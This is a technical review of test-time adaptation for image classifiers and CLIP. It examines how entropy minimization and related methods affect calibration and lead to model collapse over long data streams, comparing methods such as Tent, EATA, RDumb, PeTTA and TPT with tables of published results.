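*Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) argues, against Tent and similar methods, that predictions on some images should keep a high entropy. Severe corruption can destroy the information that distinguishes two classes, and then no network can do better than to split its probability between them. If 60% of the road patches that look the same after corruption are paint and 40% are asphalt, a confidence of 0.6 in paint is correct, but the entropy loss is lower at 0.9 and lowest at 1.

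Tent's entropy loss improves accuracy because Tent updates parameters that all images share, so the step that sharpens one image's prediction also changes the predictions for other images. A step taken directly on an image's own scores would never change its class.

A network might compute a single number for each of three foggy patches of road, the score for paint minus the score for asphalt. If the numbers are 2.0, 1.5 and −0.3, the network classifies the first two patches as paint, with confidences of 0.88 and 0.82, and the third as asphalt, with a confidence of 0.57. In this example, Tent can change only one shared shift, which it adds to all three numbers. With a step of size 1, reducing the entropy of the first two patches would raise the shift by 0.21 and 0.22, and reducing the entropy of the third would lower it by 0.07. One such step on the summed entropy therefore raises the shift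 by 0.36. The third number becomes +0.06, so the network now classifies that patch as paint too.

Tent performs the same calculation whether the patch is asphalt or paint disguised by fog, and mean confidence stays at about 0.76 in both cases. If the patch is paint, accuracy rises from two thirds to 100%, and the model goes from 9 points overconfident to 24 points underconfident. If it is asphalt, accuracy falls from 100% to two thirds, and the model goes from 24 points underconfident to 10 points overconfident.

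The method thus assumes that the more confident predictions in a batch are mostly correct and that the uncertain images need the same correction as the confident ones. Both assumptions are plausible when all the images have the same type of corruption, because it shifts their features in a similar way. The evidence in *Tent* is consistent with these assumptions but weak. On CIFAR-100-C, entropy and loss both fell after adaptation for most of the plotted points, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22.

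Wang and colleagues noted that minimizing entropy on a single image has a trivial solution, which is to assign all the probability to the most probable class. They relied on parameters shared across a batch to prevent this. Sharing makes that solution harder to reach, but predicting the same class for every image with full confidence also gives zero entropy, and some networks end up close to that state after many adaptation steps.

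### Calibration as the steps accumulate

The most direct evidence against entropy minimization comes from tracking a network as it adapts to a stream of data. Nam and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise and compared the network at the start and end of adaptation. Calibration error had tripled because the network had become more overconfident. They also measured the error in a sliding window, and it rose steadily throughout. The type of corruption never changed, so a new shift cannot explain the rise.

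This seems to conflict with the figures from Kim and colleagues given earlier, in which networks adapted with Tent had a much lower ECE than unadapted ones. But Kim and colleagues compared Tent with a network that used stored statistics, so the improvement they measured includes the benefit of recomputing the statistics. If Nam and colleagues started from a network that already used the batch's own statistics, both results can be true, because changing the statistics would immediately improve calibration and the entropy steps would then reverse part of that improvement.

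Other experiments by Kim and colleagues support this reading, because they vary the amount of entropy minimization while the network keeps using recomputed statistics. In one, images kept arriving at a fixed rate while Tent was still updating, so Tent could update on fewer batches. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

| Test set | Tent's updates | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
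|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | on every batch | 42.7% | 0.520 | 0.094 |
| ImageNet-C | as time allowed | 39.0% | 0.444 | 0.057 |
| ImageNet-R | on every batch | 41.8% | 0.583 | 0.165 |
| ImageNet-R | as time allowed | 40.7% | 0.540 | 0.133 |

On ImageNet-R, the additional updates raised accuracy by 1.1 points and confidence by 4.3. On ImageNet-C, they raised accuracy by 3.7 points and confidence by 7.6. On both datasets, the network with fewer updates was less accurate but better calibrated.

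Kim and colleagues also found that doubling Tent's loss raised accuracy and worsened ECE with a ResNet-34. They varied the weight of one entropy term in the loss of their own method, MIRA. Raising it from 0 to 2 on ImageNet-C increased accuracy from 37.2% to 40.7%, confidence from 0.372 to 0.426, and ECE from 0.033 to 0.040. On CIFAR-100-C, accuracy rose by only one point, while ECE rose from 0.038 to 0.052.

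These experiments also suggest why calibration error grows over a stream. A network can gain accuracy quickly while it is still adapting to the new conditions. Once it has mostly adapted, it has little accuracy left to gain, but the loss still falls whenever confidence rises. The loss is lowest at zero entropy and has no term that stops confidence from rising past accuracy.

### The over-certainty phenomenon

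Amin and Kim (2024) named the problem in *The Over-Certainty Phenomenon in Modern UDA Algorithms*. UDA stands for unsupervised domain adaptation, a term they use to include Tent. One of their test sets, Office-Home, contains pictures of everyday objects in 65 classes and four styles: art, clip art, product photographs and ordinary photographs. They trained an EfficientNet on three styles and adapted it to the fourth.

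They also tested T3A, which takes no gradient steps. It replaces the last layer's weights with a running average for each class, taken over the features of the test images that the network has assigned to that class. It scores a new image by the dot product of its features with each average. Entropy here is in bits.

| Style adapted to | Entropy, none | Entropy, Tent | Entropy, T3A | ECE, none | ECE, Tent | ECE, T3A |
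|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.990 | 0.782 | 0.253 | 0.313 | 0.328 | 0.433 |
| Clip art | 0.999 | 0.633 | 0.264 | 0.282 | 0.305 | 0.367 |
| Product | 0.566 | 0.416 | 0.142 | 0.194 | 0.207 | 0.225 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.084 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.043 |

In the first three rows, Tent lowered the entropy and slightly worsened the ECE, while T3A cut the entropy to about a quarter and worsened the ECE much more, by 0.12 on art. Both methods raised average accuracy, from 66.5% to 68.4% with Tent and 68.6% with T3A, so an accuracy table would not show the harm to calibration.

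The row for ordinary photographs deserves less weight. A mean entropy of 0.011 bits requires a mean confidence of at least 0.99, and because the ECE is so low, accuracy must also have been about 99%, compared with an average of about 55% on the other three styles. It seems unlikely that a network could do so well on a style that was new to it.

T3A's results show that a method can cause overconfidence without using an entropy loss. Its scores are dot products of features with averages of features, and their scale need not match that of the scores the network learned in training. If they are larger, softmax produces more extreme probabilities. T3A can also make predictions less certain, as on a mixture of three digit datasets, where it raised the entropy from 0.44 to 1.87 bits.

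Amin and Kim suspect two causes: Tent's loss lowers entropy without any constraint, and other methods treat low entropy as a sign that an image is reliable enough to learn from. They illustrate the danger with a two-class example. A training image with scores of 8.0 and 7.29 strongly resembles both classes and has an entropy of 0.92 bits. A test image with scores of 0.92 and almost zero barely resembles either class, but its entropy is lower, at 0.86 bits. Softmax depends only on the difference between scores, so the entropy doesn't reflect how weakly the test image matches both classes.

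The published version of *The Over-Certainty Phenomenon in Modern Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Amin and Kim, 2025) describes the result of lowering entropy as "sub-optimal calibration". This is a weaker claim than saying that adaptation makes calibration worse. A network can be better calibrated than it was before adaptation and still be less well calibrated than with another method, in this case the regularized method proposed in the paper.

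### SHOT and AdaContrast

In 2022, Chen and colleagues had already blamed entropy minimization for poor calibration. They compared two methods on VisDA-C, a benchmark in which a network learns 12 classes from computer renderings and then adapts to real photographs. SHOT combines entropy minimization with pseudo-labels, which are the network's own predictions used as labels. AdaContrast, their own method, has no entropy loss on individual predictions. It takes its pseudo-labels from a vote among images with similar features and trains the network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image.

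| Method | Overall accuracy | ECE | Largest gap in any bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOT | 78.3% | 0.030 | 0.392 |
| AdaContrast | 84.5% | 0.007 | 0.082 |

Chen and colleagues attribute SHOT's overconfidence to optimizing entropy "regardless of true labels". Comparing SHOT with AdaContrast can't establish this, because the methods differ in several other ways and AdaContrast is also 6 points more accurate. AdaContrast also pushes the network toward certainty, since its pseudo-labels put all the probability on one class. The source of those labels may be an important difference, because a vote among neighbors can contradict the network's own prediction, whereas an entropy step on the scores always reinforces it.

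SHOT's ECE is also low for this field. Mean confidence cannot have been more than 3 points away from accuracy, and a gap of 0.392 in one bin adds little to the ECE if the bin holds few images. Both methods started from a network trained with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the true class slightly below one. This probably limited their overconfidence from the start.

### Cases in which lower entropy helped

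Amin and Kim's own tables include several cases in which Tent lowered entropy and improved calibration. PACS is a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes, and the digits are the three collections mentioned above. The last column is calculated from accuracy and ECE, assuming that each network was overconfident at every confidence level, so that mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE.

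| Test set and network | Accuracy | ECE | Implied rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, EfficientNet | 66.5% → 68.4% | 0.198 → 0.211 | 3.2 points |
| Office-Home, MobileNet | 56.7% → 57.9% | 0.242 → 0.241 | 1.1 points |
| PACS, MobileNet | 84.1% → 84.8% | 0.111 → 0.108 | 0.4 points |
| PACS, EfficientNet | 87.3% → 88.0% | 0.105 → 0.101 | 0.2 points |
| Digits, small network | 58.9% → 64.5% | 0.301 → 0.262 | 1.5 points |

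Confidence rose in every row, as expected from the gradient. ECE worsened only where confidence rose more than accuracy. On the digits, accuracy rose by 5.5 points and confidence by 1.5, which removed 4 points of overconfidence, although the same loss harmed the EfficientNet on Office-Home. Three of the other changes are too small to matter in practice.

Tent can lower a network's mean confidence. Kim and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet classes. With Tent, accuracy rose from 23.8% to 28.2%, mean confidence fell from 0.462 to 0.451, and ECE fell from 0.224 to 0.169. Since the entropy steps raise confidence, the recomputed normalization statistics probably lowered it by more.

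Most networks in these studies were overconfident before adaptation, so Tent worsened their calibration whenever it raised confidence by more than accuracy. The clearest exception is Kim and colleagues' EfficientNet-B0, which was underconfident in the same fog where their ResNet-34 was overconfident.

Neither gap closed during adaptation, as one would expect, because the loss does not measure the gap. An operator can measure mean confidence on an unlabeled stream but not accuracy, so Tent's output alone does not show which of the two networks is overconfident.

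## Adapting for thousands of steps until the model collapses

A camera that runs for months can supply a network with millions of images, so an online method may take far more steps than it does on one corrupted test set. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps on many sets of corrupted images, including ImageNet-C. Accuracy rose and then fell. The number of steps before the decline varied with the images.

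### Two phases

To explain the decline, the team examined the embeddings the network computes just before its final layer. They used 16 categories, which cover about a fifth of ImageNet's images, and sorted the embeddings into 16 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centers.

The silhouette score measures how tight and well separated the clusters are. For one embedding it is

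(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the mean distance to the other members of its own cluster and b the mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 where clusters overlap.

The shift distance measures how far the clusters are from the right place. The team computed the mean embedding of each category on clean images, paired these means with the 16 cluster centers to minimize the average distance within pairs, and recorded that average.

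In the first phase, while accuracy was rising, the clusters tightened and stayed near the clean means. Data sets with a larger rise in silhouette score tended to have a larger rise in accuracy (correlation 0.70). In the second phase, the clusters moved away from the clean means. The more the shift distance grew, the more accuracy fell (correlation −0.79).

The drift could plausibly cause the loss of accuracy, although these correlations do not prove that it does. Tent never updates the final layer, so the boundaries between classes stay fixed after training. If a tight cluster drifts across a boundary, the model assigns all of its images to the wrong class at once.

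The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases in both phases, so tight clusters don't show that adaptation is still working. The shift distance distinguishes the phases, but computing it requires clean labeled images, which a deployed system usually lacks.

Calibration can worsen well before accuracy does, as Nam and colleagues found when they tracked Tent. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that ECE tended to rise on ImageNet-C as adapted models outperformed the source model.

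### Learning from misclassified images

Tent can improve accuracy even when the network initially misclassifies every image it adapts to, although the usual justification for the method is that confident predictions are mostly correct and can guide the rest. Press and colleagues tested this on images with Gaussian noise of severity 3. They removed every image that the network had classified correctly before adaptation, 45% of the set, and adapted the network to the remainder for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy on held-out images rose by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 points when they removed nothing. When they removed every image whose true class was among the network's ten most probable, accuracy still rose by 7.88 points.

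The correctly classified images had a mean entropy of 1.85 and the whole set 2.84, so the misclassified images must have averaged about 3.65. Tent therefore learned nearly as much from uncertain, misclassified images as from the full set. This may be because an update to shared parameters can correct part of the shift that noise causes in all the images, even when the predictions behind the update are wrong. The recomputed batch statistics may also account for some of the gain in both cases.

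### Streams of 7.5 million images

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) had already shown how widespread the decline is. They call a model collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the source model. The usual long test joined the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C into one stream of 750,000 images. They considered this stream too short and its difficulty too uneven across corruptions.

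Their replacement, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), has streams of 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 batches of 64. Each image has two corruptions, and one fades over the stream as the other grows. The team measured how hard each combination was for an unadapted ResNet-50 and chose sequences that kept its accuracy nearly constant, at about 34%, 17% or 2%. If an adapting model's accuracy falls, harder images are therefore unlikely to be the cause.

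Their own method, RDumb, adapts with the loss from EATA, which was introduced in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), and returns to the source model's parameters every 1,000 steps. EATA minimizes entropy only on images that pass two filters. In RDumb's version, an image's entropy must be below 40% of the maximum (2.76 with 1,000 classes), and its prediction must differ enough from the running average of earlier predictions. Among the images that pass, those with lower entropy count more. EATA also has a regularizer that penalizes changes to parameters that were important on the original data. ETA is the same method without the regularizer.

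The table gives mean accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50. CoTTA trains the model using an averaged copy of it, and restores a random 0.1% of the model's weights to their source values at every step.

| Method | 750,000 images | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
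| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Three other methods, RPL, SLR and CPL, also did worse than the source model at every difficulty level. Tent also recomputes batch statistics, so its gradient steps account for the entire difference between 27.9% and 1.4% on the medium streams. ETA appeared stable on the shorter stream but collapsed on the longer one.

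EATA was the only earlier gradient-based method that stayed more accurate than the source model throughout, but this did not hold for other networks. With a Vision Transformer on the medium streams, EATA reached 38.5% accuracy, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% with RDumb. Resets did not always help either, as RDumb lowered the accuracy of a Swin Transformer, a related design, from 9.3% to 8.0% on the hard streams.

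A short test can easily miss collapse. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran Tent and EATA through 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C without resets and found no collapse. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, Tent's accuracy on it had risen from 74.4% to 76.4%. This is good evidence about the first few hundred steps, but ETA ran for more than 11,000 steps on the 750,000-image stream without collapsing, and later collapsed on CCC.

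### Conditions that return

A fixed surveillance camera records the same lighting conditions day after day. Hoang, Vo and Do imitated this in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) by running models through the same sequence of corruptions 20 times. A few classes dominated each batch, as they do in video.

On CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA, a method designed for such batches, began with an error of 24.6%, compared with 43.5% for the source model. Its error rose above the source model's on the seventh visit and reached 70.3% on the twentieth. By then RoTTA was labeling almost every animal as a deer and most vehicles as airplanes. Classes with similar features in the source model were the most likely to merge, so an operator could partly predict which ones would disappear.

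Hoang and colleagues reproduced the process with a classifier for two equally common classes. Each class produces numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1, one with mean 0 and the other with mean 2. The classifier started with the correct means and updated them from its own predictions. The researchers relabeled 10% of its correct predictions of the second class as the first. The first class's estimated mean moved toward 2, so the classifier assigned more of the second class's examples to the first, which moved the mean further. In the end the classifier assigned all the data to the first class, with an estimated mean of 1 and variance of 2. Without the relabeling, the classifier remained stable.

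PeTTA monitors how far the mean features of each predicted class have moved from their values on the source data. As this distance grows, PeTTA updates the model more slowly and penalizes departures from the source parameters more heavily. It also trains the model to keep its predictions close to those of the source model. PeTTA's error on CIFAR-10-C was 24.3% on the first visit and 23.0% on the twentieth. On ImageNet-C, its error fell from 65.3% to 60.2%, while EATA's rose from 60.4% to 99.0%.

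A fixed penalty on the parameters barely helped, lowering the average error on ImageNet-C from 93.4% to 92.9%. Matching the source model's predictions by itself cut the error to 68.1%, and the full method cut it to 60.5%.

PeTTA also did better than RDumb in these tests, but that comparison is doubtful. Hoang and colleagues describe RDumb as resetting after every 1,000 images, whereas the original resets after every 1,000 batches. At 64 images per batch, their version would have adapted for about 16 steps between resets. On CCC, they report errors of 75% for RDumb, 64% for PeTTA and 83% for the source model. The original RDumb had an error of 61% on the medium streams, where the source model's error was also 83%.

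### Calibration after collapse

Suppose a ten-class model predicts the same class for every image with a confidence of 0.999. If the classes are equally common, its accuracy is 10% and its ECE is 0.999 − 0.1, or about 0.9. The table compares this model with the uniform model from earlier and with a calibrated model that has 80% accuracy. Each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other classes.

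| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Mean entropy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 0.100 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Useful and calibrated | 80% | 0.800 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Collapsed | 10% | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 8.19 |

The collapsed model has by far the best entropy and by far the worst NLL. A prediction's entropy is the NLL we would expect if the true labels occurred with the probabilities the model gives. They do for the two calibrated models, so their entropy and NLL agree. The collapsed model's probabilities don't match how often the labels occur, and its entropy is low only because it is certain. Temperature scaling could lower its confidence to 0.1 and its ECE to zero, but the model would then be effectively the same as the uniform model.

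Tent's loss averages the entropy of individual predictions, so it doesn't measure whether they are all for the same class. The entropy of the average prediction does. On a balanced stream, it is 2.30 for the useful model and 0.01 for the collapsed one. Raising e to that power gives the effective number of classes in use, which is 10 for the useful model and about 1 for the collapsed one.

*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) tracked this number on ImageNet-C and found that error tended to rise as the number fell. It also measured calibration in a Vision Transformer that learned quickly from an averaged copy of itself, on a stream in which 50 classes supplied about 84% of the images. Two of the three runs collapsed. Averaged over all three, ECE was 0.73 and NLL was 13.37, almost twice the 6.91 that a uniform guess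 over 1,000 classes would give. Since ECE cannot exceed 1, the run that did not collapse must have had an ECE of at least about 0.18, so it was badly calibrated too.

The proposed remedy, SCALAR, keeps a queue of recent predictions, rescales them so that every class receives a chosen share, and trains the model toward the rescaled predictions. With equal shares, ECE fell to 0.07 and NLL to 2.15, and no run collapsed.

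### Why some shifts lead to collapse

Entropy minimization can improve a model under one distribution shift and make it collapse under another. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to prediction bias, a skew in how often the model predicts each class. They argue that the shift pushes features of one class across a fixed decision boundary into another class's region, which creates the skew before adaptation begins, and that entropy minimization then amplifies it.

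The adapted model was a ResNet-50 trained on data from one hospital to classify patches of breast tissue as normal or tumor. About half the patches at each new hospital contained tumor. The fog row shows results for a separate network trained on ImageNet.

| Shift | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 to 4 | normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
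| Hospital 2 to 5 | normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-C, severe fog | geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Adaptation nearly removed the moderate initial skew at hospital 4. The initial skew at hospital 5 was large, and the adapted network missed every tumor there. If its confidence was also close to 1, its ECE was close to 0.5, and a rule that refers uncertain cases to a pathologist would have referred almost no cases.

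The network in the fog test probably confused fog with steam. The example of the three road patches in the previous section works the same way.

To test their explanation, Nielen and colleagues divided each image's entropy loss by the share of predictions going to its predicted class. At hospital 5, this gives a patch predicted as tumor almost six times the weight of one predicted as normal. With this change, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) averaged 96.5% over all pairs of hospitals, compared with 87.9% with Tent and 87.4% without adaptation. Because the change is so narrow, its success is better evidence for their explanation than the table above, which covers only a few chosen cases.

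Both this correction and SCALAR's default favor equal use of the classes, which is wrong when some classes are rare or absent. Amar and Lindenbaum tested on a stream with only 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. At a cautious learning rate, the error of EATA without its penalty fell from 51.2% to 44.2% over five passes. With SCALAR's equal shares, it fell only from 51.6% to 48.7%.

*Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the displacement for individual images. Neural collapse occurs late in training, when the features of each class shrink toward a single point that lines up with the final layer's weights for that class. Despite its name, it is a sign of thorough training, not failure. When corrupted images were misclassified, their features lay far from the weights of the true class and closer to those of a wrong one. This is nearly true by definition,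 since the final layer scores a class by how well features match its weights. The more informative result is that the difference widened as corruption became more severe. Entropy minimization tightens clusters around the nearest weights, so it locks more images into the wrong class as corruption worsens.

### Filters, ties to the source model, and resets

Filtering is meant to keep harmful images out of the update. Besides EATA, the best-known example is SAR, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023). SAR skips images with high entropy and seeks parameters at which entropy stays low even if they change slightly, so that one noisy update does less damage. Although Tent aims for low entropy, SAR treats very low entropy as a sign of collapse and restores the source model when a running average of the entropy falls below a set value. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends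 SAR with penalties intended to stop the features themselves from degenerating.

Filters discard useful information. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Tent learned well from misclassified images with a mean entropy of about 3.65, most of which EATA's threshold of 2.76 would probably have excluded. An entropy filter also stops working once a model has collapsed, because every prediction then passes it. EATA's second filter can still reject predictions that resemble the running average, but ETA has both filters and still collapsed on CCC. Amar and Lindenbaum also ran EATA without its penalty on a stream with changing dominant classes, and at a high learning rate it collapsed in four of eight runs.

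SAR can adapt so conservatively that it brings almost no improvement. On three of the four medical benchmarks tested by Nielen and colleagues, it avoided Tent's failures, but its balanced accuracy was identical to the unadapted ResNet's to a tenth of a point.

Keeping the model close to its source version slows adaptation. On the 750,000-image stream, EATA's penalty made it 2 points less accurate than ETA, and computing the penalty requires some images similar to the training data. PeTTA needs feature statistics from such images and a small memory of past test images.

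A weaker constraint toward the source model may only delay the collapse. Many methods train a student model on the predictions of a teacher, whose parameters are a running average of the student's. At the usual setting, the teacher keeps 99.9% of its old parameters at each step. The source model's share of the teacher is 0.999ⁿ after n steps, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) compared such teachers with one that never changes. When the loss measured only the student's agreement with the teacher, the averaged teacher gave 27.3% accuracy on one pass through ImageNet-C, 7.9% over 20 passes and 1.6% on CCC. The frozen teacher gave 28.8%, 31.3% and 27.2%. On one pass, freezing the teacher lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points with either of the two losses tested.

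Resets need no extra data and limit how long errors can build up, but they also discard what the model has learned. This does RDumb little harm because its loss adapts the model quickly. On the corruptions that Press and colleagues used for tuning, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 steps. The reset interval is not critical either, with accuracy at 42.1% for resets every 125 steps, 46.7% for every 1,000 and 46.4% for every 2,000. But these figures come from one kind of stream, and a system that needs longer to adapt would lose more from each reset.

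Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) found in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* that RDumb's accuracy drops substantially after each reset and takes time to recover. Their method resets only when predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than they were on average recently. It then restores only the layers nearest the output, and restores more of them when predictions are more concentrated. On the hard CCC streams, the complete method improved on the best earlier result by a relative 44%. The reset trigger has the same weakness as the count of effective classes, because a camera that turns toward an empty road will also produce concentrated predictions.

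None of these reset experiments measured calibration. If overconfidence builds up with each step, a reset should remove the overconfidence added since the last one. Confidence would then climb between resets and drop at each one, and a fixed confidence threshold for referring cases to a person would let through more errors just before a reset than just after it.

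## Adapting CLIP to single images

Many methods for CLIP go further than periodic resets and restore the original model after every image. They still usually make CLIP overconfident.

### Classifying with text

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called a feature, and image and text features can be compared directly. To tell dogs from wolves and foxes, CLIP encodes the phrases "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a wolf" and "a photo of a fox", and computes the cosine similarity between each text feature and the image's feature. It divides the similarities by a temperature of 0.01 and applies softmax to get a probability for each class. CLIP needs no labeled examples of the three classes, so its prediction is called zero-shot.

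The low temperature makes confidence very sensitive to the text features. If the similarities are 0.27, 0.25 and 0.24, CLIP's confidence in "dog" is 0.84. If a new prompt raises the first by 0.005 and lowers the other two by 0.005, confidence rises to 0.94.

### Test-time prompt tuning

Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, adapt the prompt and leave both encoders unchanged. Their method, TPT, treats the words "a photo of a" as four adjustable vectors. For each test image, it takes these steps:

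1. It makes 63 random crops of the image and adds the original, for a total of 64 views.
2. It computes CLIP's prediction for each view and keeps the 10% with the lowest entropy, about six views. A crop may have cut out the object, and the filter is meant to discard such views.
3. It averages the probabilities of the remaining views and takes one gradient step on the prompt to lower the entropy of that average.
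4. It classifies the original image with the new prompt, then restores the old one.

TPT raised mean accuracy on four variants of ImageNet from 57.2% to 60.8% with a ViT-B/16 Vision Transformer as the image encoder. The largest gain was on ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.8%.

The loss in step 3 has two parts. If p_i is the prediction for view i, p̄ the average and m the number of views kept, then

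H(p̄) = (1/m) Σ H(p_i) + (1/m) Σ KL(p_i ‖ p̄).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same. The first term measures the uncertainty in the individual views' predictions, and the second measures how much those predictions disagree. TPT can lower the loss by bringing disagreeing predictions closer together, which may correct a mistake. If the predictions already agree, it can lower the loss only by making them more certain.

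### Methods that change no weights

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by what they update. TPT updates parameters, while other methods update only a store of information about past images or just combine the views of the current image differently.

TDA caches image features for each class from earlier test images that CLIP classified with high confidence. When a new image resembles the cached features of a class, TDA adds to that class's score. A second cache lowers the scores of classes that are easily confused. The predictions therefore depend on earlier test images, even though the network does not change.

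A cache can raise confidence without minimizing an entropy loss. Suppose CLIP gives "dog" a score of 2 and "wolf" a score of 1, for a confidence of 0.73 in "dog". If the cache adds 1 to the "dog" score, confidence rises to 0.88. The cached labels are CLIP's own predictions, so the added score may come from earlier mistakes.

### Accuracy and calibration in the TTA-VLM benchmark

*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 methods on 15 datasets in a benchmark called TTA-VLM. Ten of the datasets cover specialised subjects such as flowers, aircraft and satellite images, and the other five are ImageNet and its variants. Eight of the methods adapt to single images and seven to a stream. The table gives results for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

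| Method | What it adapts or stores | Accuracy, ten datasets | ECE, ten datasets | Accuracy, ImageNet sets | ECE, ImageNet sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | nothing | 55.8% | 0.057 | 44.2% | 0.061 |
| TPT | prompt | 57.8% | 0.113 | 47.2% | 0.164 |
| C-TPT | prompt, with a calibration term | 57.4% | 0.066 | 46.2% | 0.120 |
| TPS | shift of the text features | 56.9% | 0.212 | 47.0% | 0.365 |
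| MTA | weighted average of views | 56.8% | 0.122 | 47.2% | 0.210 |
| TDA | cache of past images | 58.1% | 0.092 | 45.8% | 0.115 |
| DMN | memory of past images | 58.1% | 0.129 | 47.7% | 0.202 |
| ECALP | graph of past images | 59.4% | 0.322 | 46.1% | 0.530 |

Average ECE rose on both the ten specialised datasets and the ImageNet sets for every method whose calibration Sheng and colleagues measured. The accuracy gains were small, and no later single-image method beat TPT on the specialised datasets. DMN's ECE more than doubled on the specialised datasets and more than tripled on the ImageNet sets, though Sheng and colleagues describe its loss of calibration as modest.

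CLIP starts out much better calibrated than the ResNet-50 that Tent improved on ImageNet-C, and adaptation improves its accuracy much less. On ImageNet, TPT raised CLIP's accuracy from 58.2% to 60.7% but also raised its ECE from 0.020 to 0.113. If the adapted model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence rose by at least about 12 points, nearly five times the gain in accuracy.

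Like T3A, MTA and ECALP worsened calibration without taking any gradient steps. ECALP's accuracy and ECE on the ImageNet sets add up to 99%, so its mean confidence must have been close to 1. This makes its outputs almost useless as probabilities, although they are still useful for choosing a class.

The single-image methods also made confidence less useful for recognizing unfamiliar objects. Sheng and colleagues removed half of the classes from CLIP's list and measured how often an image of a listed class received higher confidence than an image of a removed one. This happened in 66.2% of random pairs without adaptation and 64.6% with TPT. Using a single temperature for the whole dataset could lower TPT's confidence overall, but there is no reason to expect it to improve how the images rank by confidence.

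### More confidence in the same answer

Adaptation can raise CLIP's confidence by improving its answer or by making it more certain of the answer it already had. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by comparing adapted and zero-shot predictions image by image on ImageNet-A, then keeping only the images whose predicted class had not changed. Accuracy on those images was therefore the same before and after adaptation.

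When accuracy is fixed, any rise in confidence adds the same amount to confidence minus accuracy. The comparison therefore separates sharpening, the concentration of probability on fewer classes, from changes in the predicted class. TPS learns a shift for each class's text feature, and DPE adjusts a typical text feature and a typical image feature for each class as it processes the stream of test images.

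| Method | Images with the same answer | Change in confidence | Change in entropy | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 82.9% | +12.9 points | −0.498 | +0.105 |
| TPS | 65.9% | +29.7 points | −1.279 | +0.203 |
| TDA | 89.9% | +8.8 points | −0.347 | +0.086 |
| DPE | 61.2% | +29.5 points | −1.209 | +0.192 |

In these results, most answers stayed the same after adaptation, and calibration on them worsened substantially. The rise in ECE therefore cannot come only from adaptation turning correct answers into confident mistakes. Comparing the rows does not rank the methods fairly, because each method left a different set of answers unchanged.

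ECE rose by less than confidence in every row. This is possible only if CLIP was initially underconfident in some confidence bins, so that part of the added confidence corrected the underconfidence and the rest caused overconfidence. Some increase may well have been justified, since an answer that adaptation doesn't change is probably more reliable than average. But the rise in ECE means that all four methods raised confidence too much.

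Across datasets and methods, ECE tended to rise most where entropy fell most. Among ImageNet-A images whose entropy fell, the more it fell, the more the gain in confidence exceeded the gain in accuracy. Jiang and colleagues found no consistent relation among images whose entropy did not fall.

### Restoring the zero-shot entropy

These findings led Jiang and colleagues to a correction that they apply after adaptation, Zero-Shot-Anchored Entropy Calibration (ZAEC). It treats CLIP's entropy before adaptation as a minimum for each image. If the adapted prediction has at least that much entropy, ZAEC leaves it alone. Otherwise it divides the adapted scores z by the temperature

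T* = min { T ≥ 1 : H(softmax(z/T)) = H(zero-shot prediction) }.

Entropy rises steadily with temperature, so a simple numerical search finds T*. The method needs no labels and doesn't change the predicted classes, so accuracy stays the same.

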